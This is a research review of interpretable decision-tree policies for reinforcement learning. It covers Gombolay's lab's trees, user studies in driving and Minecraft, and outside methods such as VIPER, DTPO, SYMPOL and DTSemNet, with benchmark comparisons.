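In the 2023 paper, 34 people worked out the outputs of an ICCT, an MLP and a set of written rules taken from an ICCT. They made three attempts with each model, each time giving one answer for acceleration and one for changing lanes. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the written rules, and rated both more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the written rules did not differ significantly.

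The results did not support two of the team's six hypotheses. The team expected practice to help people more with the tree than with the network, but first attempts were the fastest and most accurate, perhaps because people tired or because the first questions were easier. The team also expected a picture of the traffic to make the models easier to understand, but it did not significantly raise the ratings, and accuracy was slightly lower with it.

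The lab's work on policies written in plain English came closer to real use than having people work out outputs by hand. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues trained a network to turn a person's description of a strategy into a tree, as a starting point for reinforcement learning (*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, 2021, published in a journal in 2023). The network produced the right tree in 86.3% of cases on a taxi task and 80.4% on a highway task. In an earlier version of the paper, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2021), 231 people predicted what a simulated car would do next. They answered more questions correctly with a tree than with a text, but they rated a simplified text as more useful, and people with little computer science experience predicted better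 with that text.

The lab's most demanding test paired people with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) reported it in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, first presented in 2021. A person built a house from 89 pieces while the robot gathered materials and made parts. The robot used one small tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its next action. The researchers had written these trees by hand, with four leaves each. People saw either the trees with the active path highlighted, a short status text such as "Chop Birch Wood", or no explanation.

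In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Neither helped them follow the current state of the game, which they could already see on the screen.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played alongside the robot, and the team measured how long each house took. The researchers divided the players by how fast they had built a house alone. The 13 slower builders, whom they called novices, finished sooner with the status text than with no explanation or with the trees (p < 0.05 for both), and the trees did not make them faster. The 17 experts took longer when they had an explanation (p < 0.05), and were slower when the display covered both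 the robot's guess and its action than when it covered only the action. The researchers suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved.

The groups were small, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after seeing the build times, so the split needs confirmation. Both groups rated the same robot as more intelligent and a better teammate with the trees than without an explanation, although the trees had made neither group faster.

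## How other researchers have tested, used and replaced the method, 2020 to 2026

Other research groups have tested both of the lab's main types of tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, rebuilt the 2020 trees and found that converting them to crisp form can ruin a good policy. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, ran ICCTs and found that their performance was close to that of neural networks on five tasks but far behind on a sixth. Much of the other work proposes different ways to produce a readable tree and doesn't test the lab's trees.

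### Copying a trained network

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, is older than the lab's trees and is still a common point of comparison. It distills a tree from a network trained by Q-learning. It gathers its examples as DAgger does, but also uses the network's Q-values to give more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. In cart pole, for example, a state where the pole is about to fall gets more weight than one where either push would keep it up.

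VIPER's results depend heavily on the teacher network and the size of the tree. On cart pole, where the maximum score is 500, it averaged 457 with trees of depth 5 and 480 with depth 8 in the tests by Marton and colleagues, and almost exactly 500 in those by Panda and colleagues. In Vos and Verwer's *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it averaged 367 with up to 16 leaves, but the teacher network averaged only 306.

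### Refitting the tree after every batch

Vos and Verwer object to the 2020 trees because the crisp version often performs much worse than the soft one, and to ICCTs because the formulas at the leaves are harder to read than plain actions. They did not test either method. An ICCT can also have fixed outputs instead of formulas, which answers the second objection, but such trees scored lower than those with two-feature formulas on all six of the lab's tasks.

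Their own method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses policy gradients without sending gradients through the tree. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. The agent acts for 10,000 steps, and the program calculates how the probabilities in each state should change. If "left" and "right" each have a probability of 0.5 and "left" turns out better than expected, the new targets might be 0.6 and 0.4. Standard tree-building software then fits a new tree to all the targets, and the program keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, the program makes a copy of the tree in which each leaf keeps only its most probable action, and at the end it returns the best of these copies.

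Silva and colleagues had rejected this kind of rebuilding as inefficient and not guaranteed to converge. DTPO does need large batches, because a new tree loses whatever the latest batch leaves out, and a full run takes about 15 million steps. But it works well on many small problems. Vos and Verwer compared it with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves and three training runs each. VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on the other seven.

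The differences partly support the lab's argument for learning without a teacher. On a three-dimensional navigation task, the Q-learning network and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3. But on a large maze with slippery ice, the network learned well, and VIPER scored 0.62 compared with DTPO's 0.15.

DTPO also produced a cart-pole tree that is easier to understand than the lab's. It has four leaves, and two of its rules are to move left when the pole leans left and is turning left, and to move right when the pole leans right and is turning right. For a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, the authors show a tree limited to 32 leaves and acknowledge that it may be too large to interpret completely.

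### SYMPOL and the test of the 2020 trees

Marton and colleagues built SYMPOL to avoid what they call "information loss", the drop in performance between the trained model and the readable one. During training, SYMPOL chooses actions using crisp tests of one feature each, and it learns with the straight-through estimator. ICCT, published two years earlier, does the same, but Marton and colleagues neither cite nor test it.

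SYMPOL differs in some details. Each node stores a separate threshold for every feature, so a node that switches from position to angle already has a threshold for angle. All leaves have fixed outputs. Because a change to the top node's test can reroute a large share of the states, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training progresses, up to 128 times the starting amount.

For comparison, the team trained soft trees of depth 7 using its own implementation and converted them as the 2020 paper did. The scores below are averages over five training runs, with five test episodes each. Higher scores are better.

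| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, converted | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | MLP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart pole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −77 | −205 | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous | −4 | −10 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −854 | −191 |

The cart-pole result differs greatly from the lab's 499.5 for a crisp tree, but both can be right. Marton and colleagues tuned their settings for the soft tree's reward and then converted that tree to a crisp one, whereas the lab's code includes a search for the best saved models. Marton and colleagues also used deep trees, in which more conversion errors can build up.

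On lunar lander, conversion accounts for the smaller part of the gap with the MLP. The soft tree scored 365 points below the MLP, and converting it to a crisp tree lowered its score by another 97. SYMPOL has no conversion step and still averaged only −57, far from solving the task. Training a tree in crisp form avoids the loss from conversion, but a tree that tests one feature at a time and has a fixed action at each leaf may still struggle with the task.

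SYMPOL's trees are also larger than the converted trees. After pruning, they averaged 50.5 nodes including leaves, or about 25 tests, while the converted trees averaged 16.5 nodes and the distilled trees of depth 8 averaged 291.6.

One experiment with SYMPOL gives unusually direct evidence that it is useful to be able to read a whole policy. An agent had learned to cross a small grid containing lava to reach a goal in the corner. Its tree showed that it followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava, but had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included tests for the goal and solved the changed grids. An MLP can make the same mistake, but researchers could not detect it from the MLP's perfect score on the original grid.

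### Searching for the best small tree

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a search over all trees of a fixed size. The method alternates between calculating the long-term value of each state under the current tree and finding the tree that does best given those values. To find that tree, it divides the possible trees into groups, calculates an upper limit on how well any tree in each group could do, and discards groups that cannot beat the best tree found so far.

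The method needs a complete list of states, with the probability and reward of every possible move. Such a list can be made for a five-by-five grid on which a tiger hunts an antelope, but not for a car with continuous position and speed. The largest problem in the experiments had 7,958 states, and all the trees had depth 3 and therefore at most eight leaves. Given enough time, each search can find the best tree for the current values, but the final tree is guaranteed to be the best only under further conditions, one of which is that a tree of that size can express an optimal policy.

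Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT only with OMDT, an earlier exact method, and not with the lab's trees. With an hour for each problem, SPOT did better than OMDT on five of nine and worse on four. One of their arguments also supports the lab's case against distillation. They argue that a small tree imitating a complicated teacher may use its few tests to copy decisions that hardly affect the reward, when a different, simpler policy would get more reward.

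### An outside test of ICCTs

Panda and colleagues trained ICCTs alongside VIPER, neural networks and their own trees, called DTSemNet. A DTSemNet tree makes crisp decisions, but each test uses a weighted sum of all the features. The team trained five policies per method and ran each policy for 100 episodes. VIPER does not handle continuous actions, so it has no score on the last two tasks.

| Task | Maximum leaves | ICCT | VIPER | DTSemNet | Neural network |
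|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart pole | 16 | 496 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 16 | −88.6 | −83.9 | −82.5 | −84 |
| Lunar lander | 32 | −85 | 86.7 | 252.5 | 245 |
| StarCraft II zerglings | 64 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 16 | 255.6 | – | 282.5 | 276.1 |
| Bipedal walker | 128 (ICCT: 64) | 301.3 | – | 325.4 | 315.3 |

The continuous lunar-lander score is close to the 258.4 that Paleja and colleagues reported for an eight-leaf ICCT with two features per formula, so an outside group largely reproduced the lab's result. But in the version with four fixed actions, the ICCT's average of −85 is about as bad as the 2020 crisp tree's −88. Panda and colleagues conclude that the choice of tree matters less when the leaves contain formulas, which suggests that the formulas contribute a good deal to the ICCT's success.

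DTSemNet leads, but its trees are harder to read than trees that test one feature at a time. A full tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests. In lunar lander, each DTSemNet test has eight weights and a threshold, which makes 279 numbers in total. A one-feature tree of the same shape has 31 features and 31 thresholds. Comparing the two at equal height therefore favours DTSemNet.

The paper also criticises the straight-through trick, which ICCTs depend on, because the borrowed gradient can mislead training. A second problem arises when leaves contain formulas, because each example trains only the formula at the chosen leaf. If a changed test later sends that example to another leaf, the formula there has not been trained on it and does badly, so training tends to send the example back. In one prediction task, a tree trained this way ended up with only 8 well-used leaves. The team's alternative, which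 trains the four most promising leaves together and gradually narrows the choice to one, ended up with 20.

For tasks with a fixed set of actions, DTSemNet avoids the trick. It represents the tree as a neural network in which some weights encode the tests and the rest stay fixed, so the network's highest output always corresponds to the action the crisp tree would choose. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network.

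The trick had only a small effect on the continuous tasks. When the team trained DTSemNet with it, scores fell by about 5 points on lunar lander and 10 on the walker. The ICCT scored 27 and 24 points below the best DTSemNet on those tasks. Some of that gap may arise because the ICCT uses the trick more heavily, at every node, but DTSemNet's more flexible tests probably explain some of it too.

### Fewer features and fewer leaves

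Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, returns to soft trees and skips conversion. During training, a penalty pushes each node to put most of its weight on a few features, an aim it shares with the penalty the lab tried in 2019. The method turns a node's weights into shares and measures how unequal they are:

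C = (sum of squared shares − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Here d is the number of features. C is 0 when all features have equal shares and 1 when a single feature has all the weight. Weights of [2, 1, 0, 0] give shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and a C of about 0.41. Dividing 1 by the sum of squared shares gives an "effective number" of features, 1.8 in this example.

The penalty cut this number from 2.94 to 1.62 on cart pole and from 9.46 to 1.96 on a small Pac-Man game with 14 features. The trees still succeeded in every test episode of the runs that Yang reports in detail. However, each game had only two training runs. A reader also still has to combine all the leaves.

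Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start instead with large trees, of up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from neural networks. Their program counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the policy again. If the reward drops too far, it splits the batch of removed nodes in half and tries removing each half separately, so that it can keep branches that are rarely used but essential. On continuous lunar lander, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The average dropped to 137.9 at 116 leaves before recovering, but rewards varied so much between episodes that some of the recovery may be luck.

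Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a rough measure of readability and call for user studies to check it. Yang also measures tree structure and defers tests with people to future work. Gombolay's lab has gone further than its rivals by asking people to work with its trees, though the results in Minecraft were mixed.

### The lab's move to images

All these trees depend on features that mean something to a reader. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists images and text among the areas where tree models struggle. Even if a tree performed well on images, a test on the brightness of one pixel would explain little. Gombolay and Paleja, now at Purdue University, took up this problem with colleagues in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025). Drawing on a survey of interpretable reinforcement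 learning by Claire Glanois and colleagues, they require that people be able to understand both the inputs and how the model turns them into a decision. The lab's earlier trees addressed only how the model turns inputs into a decision.

Their system, iTRACE, uses a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to pick out the features that matter in a game. For a skiing game, the model chose the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. A second model writes code to measure these features in an image. The code is about 20,000 times too slow for training, so the team trains a small neural network to imitate it. The network's measurements go to a decision tree, adapted from the ICCT, that can also choose from a fixed list of actions.

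On the skiing game, a grid world and a simple highway, the trees scored higher than MLPs with the same features and nearly as high as networks that worked directly from the images. Decision trees written by the language models themselves did not work well as policies, though the models dated from 2024. The new tree chooses its features with Gumbel-Softmax, the noisy technique that had lowered ICCT scores in the lab's earlier tests.

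iTRACE weakens the objection about hand-made features but does not remove it. The team still adapted some of the code by hand. More importantly, an opaque network now supplies the values that the tree tests. If it misjudges the distance to a car, the rule on the page is still exact but the car may do the wrong thing. The network was accurate on most features, though its error on one highway feature was much larger than on the rest. The team did not test whether people understood the new trees, and relied on the lab's earlier study instead.

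### Uses outside the lab

Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown have used DDTs to represent rewards instead of policies, first in a 2022 workshop paper and then in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Learn Interpretable Reward Functions?* (2023), a version of which appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024. Their trees learn from preferences between recorded runs of an agent, and a person can inspect a trained tree to see whether it rewards the intended behaviour. Agents trained on these rewards often did about as well as agents trained on rewards from larger neural networks. Kalra and Brown found that soft outputs give an agent finer guidance during training but are harder to read than crisp ones.

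Engineers have also tried the trees for controlling heating. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* distills a trained controller into DDTs with 3 to 31 tests, which departs from the lab's principle of learning without a teacher. The method builds each tree in stages because, when all the nodes of a soft tree train together, a change near the top can disrupt everything below it. Over 14 days of test data, trees built this way came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees with the same number of tests, provided they had enough tests.

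There is less evidence of practical use. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) describes the lab's 2023 paper as confirming that ICCTs work "in real field conditions", but the highway in the 2023 paper was simulated. None of the studies described here reports everyday use of the lab's trees.
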